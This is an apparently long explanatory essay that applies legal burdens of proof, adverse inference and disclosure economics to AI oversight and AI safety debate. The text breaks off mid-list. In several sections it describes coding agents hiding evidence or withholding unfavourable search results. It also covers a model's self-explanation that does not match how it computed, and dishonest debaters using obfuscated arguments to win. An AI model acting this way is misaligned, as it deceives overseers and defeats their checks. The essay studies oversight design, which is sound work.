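The threshold sets how much proof is enough, and the burden of proof determines which party must supply it. Lawyers commonly give four grounds for placing the burden on a party: it wants to change the existing situation, it can get the evidence more easily, its claim is unlikely to be true, or a mistake in its favour would do more harm than a mistake against it.

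Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that a well-placed burden reduces the cost of getting information to the court. Suppose, for example, that agents claim approval for 100 changes, 90 of which were approved. An agent can prove an approval in one minute by forwarding an email, while the security team needs 30 minutes to prove that it never gave one. Assume that each side offers proof only when it is right. If the agents carry the burden, they spend 90 minutes on the 90 approved changes. If the security team carries it, the team spends 300 minutes on the other 10. But if an agent needed 10 minutes to find each email, the agents would spend 900 minutes, and it would take less time to put the burden on the security team. The best placement therefore depends on how often each side is right as well as how easily each can produce evidence.

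The grounds can conflict. Take claim (b), that no other service calls the function the agent wants to delete. Suppose such claims are true 98% of the time, the owners of each service can easily search their own code, and the agent can't see all of that code.

| Ground | Who should carry the burden |
|---|---|
| Who wants a change | The agent, which wants to delete the function |
| Who has cheaper access to the evidence | The owners, who can search their own code |
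| What is usually true | The owners, because a caller exists only 2% of the time |
| Which mistake is worse | The agent, because a wrong deletion could stop the payroll |

The company can avoid much of this conflict by splitting the burden of proof, as criminal courts do with self-defence. It could require the owners to list the calls their services make, and still refuse the deletion if the agent leaves the matter in doubt.

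In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) finds that when a dispute is about how one party behaved, placing the burden of proof on the other party has the greatest effect on behaviour. This creates another conflict when the question is whether the coding agent ran its tests properly, because the overseer would bear the burden although the agent has the test logs.

### Burdens that move during an argument

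Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which falls on whichever side would probably lose if the argument stopped now. No law assigns it, and it can change sides many times. Their murder example shows how:

1. The prosecution proves that the accused killed the victim and meant to. The accused will lose unless the defence responds.
2. A defence witness says that the victim threatened the accused with a knife. Now the prosecution risks losing.
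3. A prosecution witness says that the accused had time to run away. If the court finds this convincing, the defence has to respond again.
4. The defence shows that the prosecution's witness was a friend of the victim. This doesn't prove that the witness is wrong, but it removes the reason to believe the testimony, so the prosecution is losing once more.

The burden of persuasion stays with the prosecution throughout. In Prakken and Sartor's logic, the prosecution's argument has to defeat every counterargument by the margin that the standard of proof requires, so the defence only needs one counterargument that is not defeated by that margin. Some legal writers say that the burden of production moves back and forth between the parties, but Prakken and Sartor think they are confusing it with the tactical burden, which does move. Once a party has produced enough evidence, it has met the burden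 of production for good.

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes a computer model that assigns the burden of proof separately for each premise of an argument. An ordinary premise needs support from the start. An assumption holds until somebody questions it, and then needs support. An exception defeats the argument only if somebody supports it with evidence. Suppose the coding agent argues that its change may ship because it has approval, and nobody offers evidence on any of the points below.

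| Point | Type | Nobody questions it | Somebody questions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change has approval | Ordinary premise | Argument fails | Argument fails |
| The approver had the authority to approve it | Assumption | Argument stands | Argument fails |
| The approver later withdrew the approval | Exception | Argument stands | Argument stands |

Evidence is missing in every row, but the effect of its absence depends on who has to supply it. An overseer that applied one default to the whole argument would miss these differences.

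In the model, each statement also has its own standard of proof. The weakest standard requires only one supporting argument whose premises hold, so a claim and its opposite can both meet it. A stricter standard requires the best argument for the statement to be stronger than the best one against it. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that these standards match real legal ones, and they leave "beyond a reasonable doubt" for later research.

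This model can treat an unsettled claim as if it were false. Suppose one engineer reports that the payroll system calls the function, and an equally reliable engineer reports that it doesn't. The claim "payroll calls the function" then fails the stricter standard, and so does an objection to the deletion that relies on it. The deletion can go ahead as if payroll certainly didn't call the function. Gordon and colleagues note that logicians disagree about whether an unresolved conflict should have this effect. It would be dangerous for an overseer, but it is easy to prevent. If "payroll does not call the function" is an ordinary premise of the argument *for* deletion, the same conflict blocks the deletion.

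### When every part is probable and the whole is not

In another case that Hunt and Mostyn discuss, Mostyn had to decide whether a mother had turned off her seriously ill daughter's oxygen. There were three possibilities: nobody had turned it off and a nurse was mistaken, a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had done it deliberately. The local authority's lawyer asked him to decide first whether anybody had turned it off, and then who.

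Mostyn showed the flaw in this with made-up figures. Suppose there is a 55% probability that somebody turned off the oxygen, and that if somebody did, there is a 60% probability it was the student nurse and a 40% probability it was the mother. Under the lawyer's method, the first step turns the 55% into a certainty, so the claim that the student nurse did it by accident counts as proved at 60%. Its actual probability is 55% × 60%, or 33%. The probability that it was the mother is 22%, and the most likely explanation, at 45%, is that nobody turned the oxygen off.

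A legal claim can be more likely false than true even when each of its elements is more likely true than false, which legal scholars call the conjunction problem. If a claim has two independent elements, each with a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true is 0.49. According to *Death of Paradox*, American courts tell juries to decide each element in turn and to find for a plaintiff who proves each one, so a jury can hold a defendant liable even when the whole claim is more likely false than true.

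*Conjunction of Evidence and Multivalent Logic* (2014) proposes replacing ordinary probability with a logic in which statements can be partly true. Such logics usually give "A and B" the lower of the two values, here 0.7. That may suit vague statements, such as that a man is tall and old. It doesn't help an overseer that needs to know how often reports like this one contain a mistake, which is still 51% of the time.

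The problem grows with the number of parts, and AI systems often write reports with many subclaims. If a report's conclusion requires 20 independent subclaims to be true, and each has a probability of 0.95, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.36. For the conclusion to reach 0.9, each subclaim would need a probability of about 0.995. The same arithmetic applies to a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use.

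Subclaims are often not independent, though. Two that rely on the same test log may be right or wrong together. If each has a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, depending on how they are related. If the conclusion needs only one of the two, and they are independent, its probability is 0.91. Before accepting a report, an overseer therefore has to work out how the doubts about its subclaims together affect the conclusion, rather than just check each subclaim separately.

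### "Not proved" and "false"

A claim is not proved if the party with the burden of persuasion fails to convince the court that it is true. As Prakken and Sartor note, the court doesn't have to be convinced that the claim is false. An acquittal therefore doesn't establish innocence. A criminal jury found O.J. Simpson not guilty of murder, and he later lost a civil case about the same killings. The two results are compatible because evidence can meet the civil standard without meeting the criminal one.

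Scottish criminal courts long had separate verdicts of "not guilty" and "not proven". Chalmers, Leverick and Munro (2021) call "not proven" a historical accident. In the early 17th century, juries began to say whether individual facts were proven or not proven. In 1728, juries reasserted their right to find an accused person "not guilty", but "not proven" remained as a second form of acquittal.

Scots law's two acquittal verdicts, "not guilty" and "not proven", had the same legal effect, and the law never defined the difference between them, so jurors supplied their own definitions. The Scottish Government's *The not proven verdict and related reforms* summarises research with mock juries. Jurors who chose "not proven" often said that the evidence fell short or that they couldn't choose between two accounts, while those who chose "not guilty" often believed that the accused was innocent or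 that a witness had lied. But nearly a third of the mock jurors thought "not proven" was meant for compromise between jurors, and some wrongly believed that it allowed a retrial.

Critics said the not proven verdict distressed victims and left a stigma on people the court had acquitted. In 2019–20 it accounted for 25% of outcomes for people tried for rape or attempted rape, compared with 1% for all crimes. Its defenders, including the Law Society of Scotland in *Concerns remain as new era begins with not proven abolition* (2025), considered it a safeguard against wrongful convictions.

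The Scottish Parliament passed the *Victims, Witnesses, and Justice Reform (Scotland) Act 2025* (2025) on 17 September 2025, and it received Royal Assent on 30 October. The Scottish Government's *Abolition of not proven verdict* (2025) announced that new criminal trials would have only two verdicts, "guilty" and "not guilty", from 1 January 2026. A conviction now needs 10 of 15 jurors instead of a simple majority. If fewer than 10 jurors vote to convict, *Criminal juries and verdicts* (2025), the relevant part of the Act, requires a verdict of "not guilty", so the verdict is the same whether nine jurors are sure of guilt or all 15 think the accused innocent.

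This may be fair to the accused, who has to live with the verdict, but it would suit an overseer's log poorly. Stigma doesn't apply to a claim, and later readers need to know why the overseer rejected it. The main faults of "not proven" were that nobody had defined it and that it had the same legal effect as "not guilty". An overseer can define "unproved" as "the evidence did not reach the threshold for this decision", and can reopen the question when more evidence arrives. In discussions before the Scottish reform, most participants from the legal profession said that if only two verdicts remained, they should be "proven" and "not proven", because a jury judges the prosecution's case and not the person's innocence. Groups with fewer lawyers leaned towards "guilty" and "not guilty", which they thought juries understood.

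Suppose the overseer assigns a probability of 0.8 to claim (a), that the change has security approval. The change affects the login system, where the threshold is 0.9, so the overseer rejects the claim. If it does this with 100 such claims and logs each one as "false", anyone who later checks the agents' honesty will count 100 false statements, although about 80 of them were true. If it instead logs "unproved: probability 0.8, threshold 0.9" and lists the records it searched, another overseer could accept the same claim for a decision with a threshold of 0.5.

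## When should silence count against the party that holds the evidence?

An overseer that logs claim (a) as "unproved" has searched the company's records for a security approval, but it may not have asked the coding agent for one. If it asks the agent to forward the approval and the agent sends nothing, the overseer might draw an adverse inference, which means concluding that evidence a party withheld or destroyed would have hurt that party.

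For centuries, courts have counted silence against a party that holds the evidence. In the English case of Armory v Delamirie (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith's shop, where an apprentice removed the stone and handed back the empty socket. The goldsmith didn't produce the stone at the trial. The judge told the jury to assume it was the finest stone that would fit the socket, and to award the boy its value. If the stone was worth less, the goldsmith could have shown it to them.

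### Missing entries in regular records

Sometimes a record lacks an entry even though nobody chose to withhold anything. US courts normally exclude hearsay, which is an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. Rule 803(7) of the Federal Rules of Evidence makes an exception for missing entries in business records. vLex's *§ 33.11 Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. The prosecution has to show that the company hadn't rented the car to a customer, and a witness may testify that the company's computer shows no rental for that period.

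Justia's text of *Rule 803* allows this only if the business regularly kept records of matters of that kind. This is a completeness condition, much like the head of security's statement about Payments approvals. Teaching notes from Indiana University add that a party probably has to show that the business would regularly have recorded the missing detail. Their example is a record that doesn't mention a second person in the room. Even careful minutes might leave out someone who took no part in the meeting.

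Rule 803(10), which covers public offices, also requires a diligent search, as set out in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*. In a criminal trial, the prosecution may offer a written certificate that the search found nothing, but the defence can object, make the prosecution bring a witness, and question that witness about the search.

UNC School of Government's *Rules 803(7) and 803(10)* opens with the question of whether a lack of citations in North Carolina criminal appeals would prove that nobody uses either rule. It wouldn't, because appeal judgments mostly record disputes. Lawyers could use both rules every week without anyone appealing over them.

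### Evidence that a party withholds or loses

The missing-witness inference depends on a party being able to choose whether to produce the witness. In Graves v. United States (1893), the US Supreme Court said that if only one side can produce a witness who could clear up a matter, and it doesn't, the jury may presume that the testimony would have hurt that side. But the Court overturned the conviction because the prosecutor had drawn attention to the absence of the defendant's wife. The law at the time didn't allow her to testify at her husband's trial, so her absence was no evidence of what she would have said.

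Lost evidence is harder to interpret, because a party may have lost it by accident. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), several federal appeal courts used to accept that carelessness could be enough for an adverse inference. Civil Procedure Rule 37(e) changed this for electronic data in 2015. Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) lists what a court must find before it imposes any sanction: the party should have kept the data because it expected litigation, it didn't take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace the data. Even then, the court may presume the data were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them. According to the drafters' commentary, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, carelessly lost data could have helped either side.

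Suppose 200 companies each hold a server log that matters to a lawsuit, and half of the logs are unfavourable to their owners. A faulty backup system destroys five logs of each kind. A log lost this way is no more likely than any other to be unfavourable, which supports the drafters' reasoning. But suppose some companies also delete 20 unfavourable logs on purpose. Now 25 of the 30 missing logs, or 83%, are unfavourable. Under Rule 37(e), a court that can't tell why a particular log is missing may not presume it was unfavourable, even though it probably was. The rule protects careless parties, but it also lets some dishonest ones avoid the presumption.

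An overseer that finds gaps in a coding agent's logs may learn more by looking at many gaps together. If the gaps are much more common just after failed tests, a random fault in the logging system is unlikely to have caused them.

### Allegations that nobody denies

In a US civil case, failing to deny an allegation can also count as admitting it. Rule 8(b)(6), quoted in Open Casebook's *Basics of Pleading and Rule 11*, applies this to any allegation a party has to respond to, except one about the amount of damages. Casebriefs' *King Vision Pay Per View, Ltd. v. J.C. Dimitri’s Restaurant, Inc* describes defendants who neither admitted nor denied the claims in 30 of the 35 paragraphs of their response, and the court treated those claims as admitted.

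Under Rule 8(b)(5), a party that doesn't know whether an allegation is true can say so, and that answer counts as a denial, so the other side must prove the point. But courts don't accept every plea of ignorance. In 1973 a federal court in Pennsylvania held that the machinery company Crompton & Knowles had admitted making a machine, because it claimed not to know whether it had made it when it was in a position to know.

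An admission under Rule 8(b)(6) saves the court from hearing evidence on points that nobody disputes, and it doesn't depend on how likely the allegation is. The rule is fair because the defendant receives specific allegations, knows it must answer them, and may answer "I don't know". If no response is required, the court treats the allegation as denied. The same conditions matter for unchallenged statements in AI debate.

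An overseer could give the coding agent a similar form, with numbered questions such as "Did any test fail?" and "Did you edit files outside this project?" The agent would answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". A blank would be much more suspicious than the same omission from a summary in the agent's own words, since a summary has to leave out most things.

### Why US prosecutors can't use a defendant's silence

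In Griffin v. California (1965), a man on trial for murder did not testify. The prosecutor told the jury that the defendant must know what had happened and hadn't explained it, and the judge said the jury could take his silence into account. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The Fifth Amendment gives people a right not to testify against themselves, and the Court reasoned that letting the prosecutor or judge treat silence as evidence of guilt penalises people for using that right.

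The Court also quoted an older judgment noting that an innocent person may be too timid or nervous to testify safely. A defendant who testifies may also have to answer questions about past convictions. Two justices dissented, arguing in part that jurors will notice the silence anyway and that a judge's guidance might stop them from reading too much into it. This worry is reasonable, but guidance could also encourage jurors to hold the silence against the defendant when they would otherwise have ignored it.

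The US Supreme Court has allowed silence to count against a party in civil cases since 1976. In England, a 1994 law lets criminal juries draw some inferences from a defendant's silence, but they can't convict on silence alone.

Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein argued in 2000 that a right to silence also helps innocent people who do speak. If silence counted against suspects, guilty ones would invent stories, and juries would trust every suspect's story less. With the right, some guilty suspects say nothing, which makes the remaining stories more believable. The argument depends on guilty suspects preferring silence to a good lie, and some surely don't.

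An AI agent has no Fifth Amendment right, so the Court's main reason doesn't apply to it, but the practical reasons do. An agent may stay silent because its operator told it to keep a document confidential, and an agent that expects a penalty for silence may make up an answer.

### The EU's rules for defective software

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products even if they weren't at fault. It covers software, and its preamble expressly includes AI systems.

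Suppose an AI system that controls a family's boiler lets it overheat, and the house catches fire. The family still has to prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between them, but the maker holds most of the evidence. Under Article 9, if the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, the court must require the maker to disclose relevant evidence it has, such as the records of a recent update. The request has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the maker to present the evidence in an easily understood form. Under the preamble, the maker may also have to create new documents by compiling what it has.

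Article 10 then tells the court what to presume.

| What happens | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | The product was defective |
| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
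| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and the family shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. A refusal to disclose establishes only the defect, so it doesn't win the whole case for the family.

The presumption against a maker that withholds evidence is partly a punishment. Its stated purpose in the preamble is to give makers an incentive to disclose, and it applies whether or not makers that refuse usually have something to hide. Under Rule 37(e), by contrast, a court must find bad intent before it presumes that the missing evidence was unfavorable. The preamble also extends the rule on safety breaches to products that lack a logging function required by law, so a maker can't avoid the presumption by never collecting the evidence.

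The presumption for excessively difficult cases can apply even when the maker has handed over everything, because the family may still be unable to show why a machine-learning system did what it did. Under the preamble, the family doesn't have to explain the system's inner workings. It only has to show that a defect was likely, where national law might otherwise demand a high degree of probability. The presumption may help much less in a country whose courts already accept "more likely than not".

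The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and its predecessor still applies to older ones. A correction moved the start forward by one day, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Less than four months before the start date, the law firm found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had fully written the directive into national law. It also reported that draft laws in Finland and Sweden describe "excessive difficulties" in less demanding terms, which may conflict with the directive. Germany passed its law in October, and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects its practical effects to become clear only after the first court decisions.

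Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and they can't claim it for property used exclusively for work. So if the coding agent's deletion crashed the payroll system, the company couldn't use these rules against the agent's developer.

### How silence can reveal the worst

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that people can learn a lot from silence even without a court order. Suppose five developers sell coding agents that score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 on a standard test, and each developer knows its own agent's score. Buyers pay more for an agent they expect to be better, but they see a score only if the developer publishes it.

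1. If all five developers stay silent, buyers expect the average score of 60 from each. The developer with 100 does better by publishing.
2. The average among the other four is 50, so the developer with 80 publishes.
3. The average among the remaining three is 40, so the developer with 60 publishes.
4. The average of the last two is 30, so the developer with 40 publishes.
5. Only the developer with 20 is still silent, and buyers now know its score.

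Economists call this process unravelling. It leads buyers to assume, as the judge required in the jewel case, that whatever a party won't show is as bad for that party as it could be. But it works only if developers can't fake scores, publishing is free, and buyers know that every developer has a score and think through what silence implies.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that publishing costs stop the process early. Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, publishing costs 0.1, and developers with quality below t stay silent. A developer at t gets t − 0.1 from publishing and t/2 from staying silent, because buyers treat it like the average silent developer. The two are equal when t is 0.2, so developers below 0.2 stay silent and buyers assume their quality is 0.1. If publishing costs 0.3, developers below 0.6 stay silent and buyers assume their quality is 0.3. Silence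 therefore counts less against a party when evidence costs more to provide.

### When the claimant may have nothing to show

Ronald Dye examined another obstacle in 1985. Some parties are silent because they have no evidence, and they can't prove that they have none.

Suppose again that quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and that disclosure is free. Each claimant has evidence of its quality with probability q, whatever that quality is. A claimant with evidence discloses it if its quality is above t, the quality the overseer assumes when a claimant is silent. The silent group then contains

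- claimants without evidence, who make up a share 1 − q of all claimants and have an average quality of 1/2
- claimants hiding poor evidence, who make up a share qt and have an average quality of t/2.

If the overseer reads silence correctly, t is the average quality of this whole group:

t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Rearranging gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

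t = √(1 − q) / [1 + √(1 − q)]

If q is 0, t is 0.5, and the overseer learns nothing from silence. As q rises, t falls to 0.41 at q = 0.5 and 0.24 at q = 0.9. At q = 1, t is 0, which is the complete unravelling that Grossman and Milgrom described.

Out of 1,000 claimants at q = 0.9, 100 have no evidence and about 216 are hiding poor evidence. The overseer treats all 316 as having a quality of 0.24. This is right on average, but the 100 without evidence have an average quality of 0.5, so the overseer underrates them as a group because the others hide their evidence.

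A wrong estimate of q makes this worse. Suppose the overseer assumes q is 0.9 when it is 0.5. It assigns silent claimants a quality of 0.24, so claimants with evidence of anything better disclose it. Most of the silent claimants have no evidence, and the average quality of the whole silent group is 0.43, far above the overseer's estimate.

### Do people read silence correctly?

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the theory in a laboratory experiment, published in 2021 as *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to show it to a receiver, but couldn't lie about it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more when the guesses were high. If the process unravelled completely, receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

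Senders usually showed high numbers and often hid low ones. Receivers guessed too high when a sender was silent, so senders benefited from hiding low numbers. When asked what receivers would guess, senders were accurate on average, which suggests that they were taking advantage of receivers' trust. Receivers became more sceptical if they learned the true number after every round.

Every receiver knew that the sender had seen the number and could show it for free, so these were ideal conditions for distrusting silence. People outside the laboratory seldom know this much or get such quick feedback, and an overseer may never learn whether a claim it accepted was true. But the experiment doesn't show that people are too trusting in general. When many parties have no evidence to show, a receiver who assumes the worst is too suspicious.

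### Applying this to an AI agent

An overseer should count silence against an AI claimant only if the claimant probably had the evidence, could easily supply it, and knew that the overseer expected it. Otherwise, an honest claimant may well be silent too.

The overseer can combine the three into a detection rate by multiplying their probabilities. Suppose an agent whose change has approval has a 95% chance of still having the email. If it has the email, it has a 95% chance of being able to forward it, and if it can, a 95% chance of realising that it should. The detection rate is then 86%. If the prior probability of approval is 50% and agents never forge approvals, silence lowers the probability of approval to 12%. But if vague instructions gave the agent only a 50% chance of realising that the overseer wanted the email, silence would lower the probability only to 35%.

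The overseer can also measure this rate directly by asking agents for proof of 100 approvals it knows are real and counting how many they can prove. A low number might have a harmless cause. For example, an agent that keeps no memory between sessions may be unable to find an approval it received yesterday.

For claim (b), that no other service calls the function, the agent's silence is weaker evidence because the agent can't see all of the company's code. But it knows where it looked, so if it reports that 12 services don't call the function and leaves out the other 8, the overseer should ask about those 8. If the agent searched them and won't give the results, it is probably hiding a caller. If it couldn't open them, their owners should search them.

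For claim (c), that the algorithm is correct on every input, the overseer might ask for a machine-checkable proof. Such a proof could take far more work than writing the algorithm, so a missing proof is weak evidence of a mistake. The overseer can still refuse the change until it has a proof, but it should log the claim as unproved rather than false.

### Knowledge that a model can't explain

Disclosure theory assumes that a party that knows something can also show it, which may not be true of an AI model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. The model got the sum right, but when the researchers asked how, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which it hadn't used.

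Suppose a model declares 100 algorithms correct, and 95 of them are. The model can justify only 30 of the 100 in a way the overseer can check, and all 30 are correct. If the overseer rejects the other 70, it rejects 65 correct algorithms. The model's failure to justify an algorithm in this way lowers the probability that the algorithm is correct only from 0.95 to about 0.93. The problem may grow as models improve, because a more capable model may reach more correct conclusions that a weaker overseer can't follow.

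Pressing the model for an explanation may not help either, because the model could give a plausible one that has little to do with how it reached its answer, as Claude did without being pressed. Unravelling requires evidence that nobody can fake, and a verbal explanation meets that requirement only if the overseer can check its steps.

The company that built the model may be equally unable to explain it. Under the EU directive, such a company could lose because it can't rebut a presumption that its product was defective. This can be a fair way to decide who pays for a fire, since the company chose to sell the product, but the presumption doesn't make it any more likely that the product was defective.

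An overseer can instead use evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself, such as how often its past claims about similar algorithms proved right. But the overseer also has to consider that a model might withhold an explanation it could give. The court in Crompton & Knowles could reject the company's plea of ignorance because the company clearly ought to know what it had made, but it is harder to tell what a model ought to be able to explain.

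The overseer could take cases where it already knows the answer and compare the model's explanations. Suppose the model clearly explains 90 of 100 algorithms when an explanation would help get them accepted, but only 10 of 100 equally difficult ones when it would expose a mistake. Inability then probably doesn't explain the model's silence, so the overseer has good reason to count that silence against it.

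## Who should win an AI debate when neither side can settle the claim?

An overseer that can't follow a model's explanation can ask a second model to look for flaws in it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, just as a beginner who can't assess a professional's move in the game of Go can still count the score at the end.

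The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

### Narrowing a dispute to one point

In an example from "AI Safety via Debate", one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge may be able to check that claim, and doesn't have to compare the beaches or the weather. If the first system changes its answer to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because Bali had already beaten Alaska.

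Debaters can also shrink a claim that is too big for the judge to check. Suppose the judge can test whether a single number is prime but can't count the primes up to 100. There are 25, and a dishonest debater says 26. The debater has to split its claim, so it says there are 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The opponent knows the second figure should be 10 and disputes it. The debater splits that range again, and after about seven rounds it is defending a false claim about a single number, such as that 91 is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 × 13. A debate about the primes up to a billion would need only about 30 rounds.

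With perfect play and unlimited computing power, such debates could settle any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the opponent has to know which half of the range is wrong, and a real debater, whose computing power is limited, may not.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate about a software change. The attacker says a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The defender traces the calculation, and the dispute narrows to one library function and then to which version of the library the company runs. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

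Similarly, an attacker could refute the coding agent's claim (c), that its algorithm is correct on every input, by producing one input on which it fails. If the attacker finds none, the judge has to decide how strongly that supports the claim.

### What does an unchallenged statement show?

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (abramdemski, 2020) asked what instructions a judge should follow. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI debate, suggested a rule that depends on the time remaining. With no time left, the judge should make its best guess. If there was time for a challenge and N further steps, but neither side challenged anything, the judge should assume that each side could have defended all its statements in a debate of N steps.

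Christiano added that this assumption is wrong early in training. Even late in training, silence shows only that neither debater expected to gain much from a challenge.

The formula for an empty search shows how much an opponent's training affects the probability that an unchallenged statement is true. Suppose a statement has a 0.5 probability of being true, and debaters never challenge true statements. If a well-trained opponent would challenge 90% of false statements, an unchallenged statement has a 0.91 probability of being true. If an untrained opponent would challenge only 10%, the probability is 0.53. For the last statement of the debate, the probability stays at 0.5 because nobody could reply.

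Demski considered and rejected a rule from school debating that rewards whoever speaks last. Under this rule, a statement stands unless somebody refutes it, and a refutation stands unless somebody refutes it in turn.

Demski also doubted that debaters would have any reason to support their answers. In an imaginary debate about the sum of a long list, the judge can add only two numbers at a time. The first debater says the total is 92 and gives no support. The second says it is 91, with 50 from the first half of the list and 41 from the second. The first debater calls this a lie and says nothing more. The judge can't check either total, and splitting the sum has only given the second debater more statements to defend. But the judge knows that the debater who answers first can choose the best answer and is usually right, so it picks 92.

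Christiano replied that under his rule, a debater that justifies its answer beats one that neither justifies its own nor challenges the other's. He also said that a judge with no time left shouldn't accept "X because Y and Z" unless Y, Z and the step to X are all obvious. So his rule, unlike the school rule, counts a debater's silence against it only if it had time to respond. He said that how much the silence should count is still an open research question.

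A US civil defendant who doesn't deny an allegation can end up admitting it, but that defendant can answer every paragraph of the complaint, while a debater often can't answer every statement the other side makes. Under the rules OpenAI's researchers used at the end of 2019, once the debaters disagreed about one statement, the rest of the debate covered only that statement, and so did the judge's decision. An opponent that attacks one statement out of ten hasn't accepted the other nine, so the judge shouldn't record them as established.

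### A mistake that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, if a debater used an ambiguous phrase and later changed its meaning, the opponent could question a saved copy of the debater from before the change. But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which contain a fatal mistake that neither debater can locate.

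A dishonest debater can build a flawed argument without knowing where the mistake is. It asserts a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, uses the subclaim to support the answer, and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the debater makes ten independent assertions of this kind, the chance that all ten are true is only about one in a thousand. The debater can probably prove almost anything from the false ones, but it can't identify them.

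Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody knew how to factor. A quick mathematical test shows that it isn't prime, but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it must be prime. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but if it could reliably tell which one for any X, it could find the factors. It can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

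They don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the proof of the test would be easy to find, while a mistake about the factors wouldn't be. Finding no mistake would then be much better evidence for the proof than for the dishonest argument. But in the physics debates, they could find no such difference between honest and dishonest arguments.

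Suppose an argument has a 0.5 probability of containing a mistake. If it does, one of its 1,000 steps is wrong, and the opponent can only check one step at random. If the opponent finds nothing, the probability of a mistake falls only to 0.4997.

The judge's default verdict therefore decides these debates. If the judge accepts every argument in which nobody has found a mistake, dishonest debaters can win with obfuscated arguments. If the judge rejects every argument that the opponent says has a mistake somewhere, honest debaters lose with long, correct arguments. Honest arguments were often long. Barnes and Christiano drew two as trees, and each already had around 30 parts with less than half of the tree filled in. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single part to favour the honest side on it.

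Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough to fail only when many of its parts are wrong.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the defender writes out every step of its argument at a level that a person could check, so it can't hide a mistake in a vague subclaim. The attacker names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The defender loses if the step is wrong; otherwise, the attacker loses.

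The judge checks one step, whether the argument has a hundred steps or a million. An honest debater needs only slightly more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

When a step depends on human judgement, the defender gives a probability. In a review of research on caffeine and learning, it might say that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in a particular study. If the attacker objects, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75%. This version works well only if small errors in these probabilities don't add up to a large change in the conclusion.

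No human takes part after training. The system accepts the defender's answer unless the attacker points out a flaw, which amounts to a closed-world rule for flaws. The rule is reasonable here because the attacker can check every step and would probably have found any flaw.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model may solve a problem quickly by using shortcuts it learned in training, while an argument that people could check would be far too long to write. If a model takes 10,000 steps and each needs another 10,000 to explain, the full argument has 100 million steps.

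The defender could instead write out its own 10,000 steps and expand only the one that the attacker disputes, which would take 20,000 steps in all. But this brings back obfuscation, because if neither debater knows whether the unexpanded steps are right, the attacker doesn't know which one to dispute. One remedy might be for the attacker to set similar problems to which it secretly knows the answers. If the defender can't solve those, its confidence about the disputed steps is little evidence that they are right. This resembles planting known callers in a company's code to test a search. The remedy works for only some kinds of problem.

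### Making the prover find the error

Prover-estimator debate, first published in June 2025, changes who has to find the mistake. One AI system, the prover, defends a claim. Another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true. In the July 2026 version by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover says whether the claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is.
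2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
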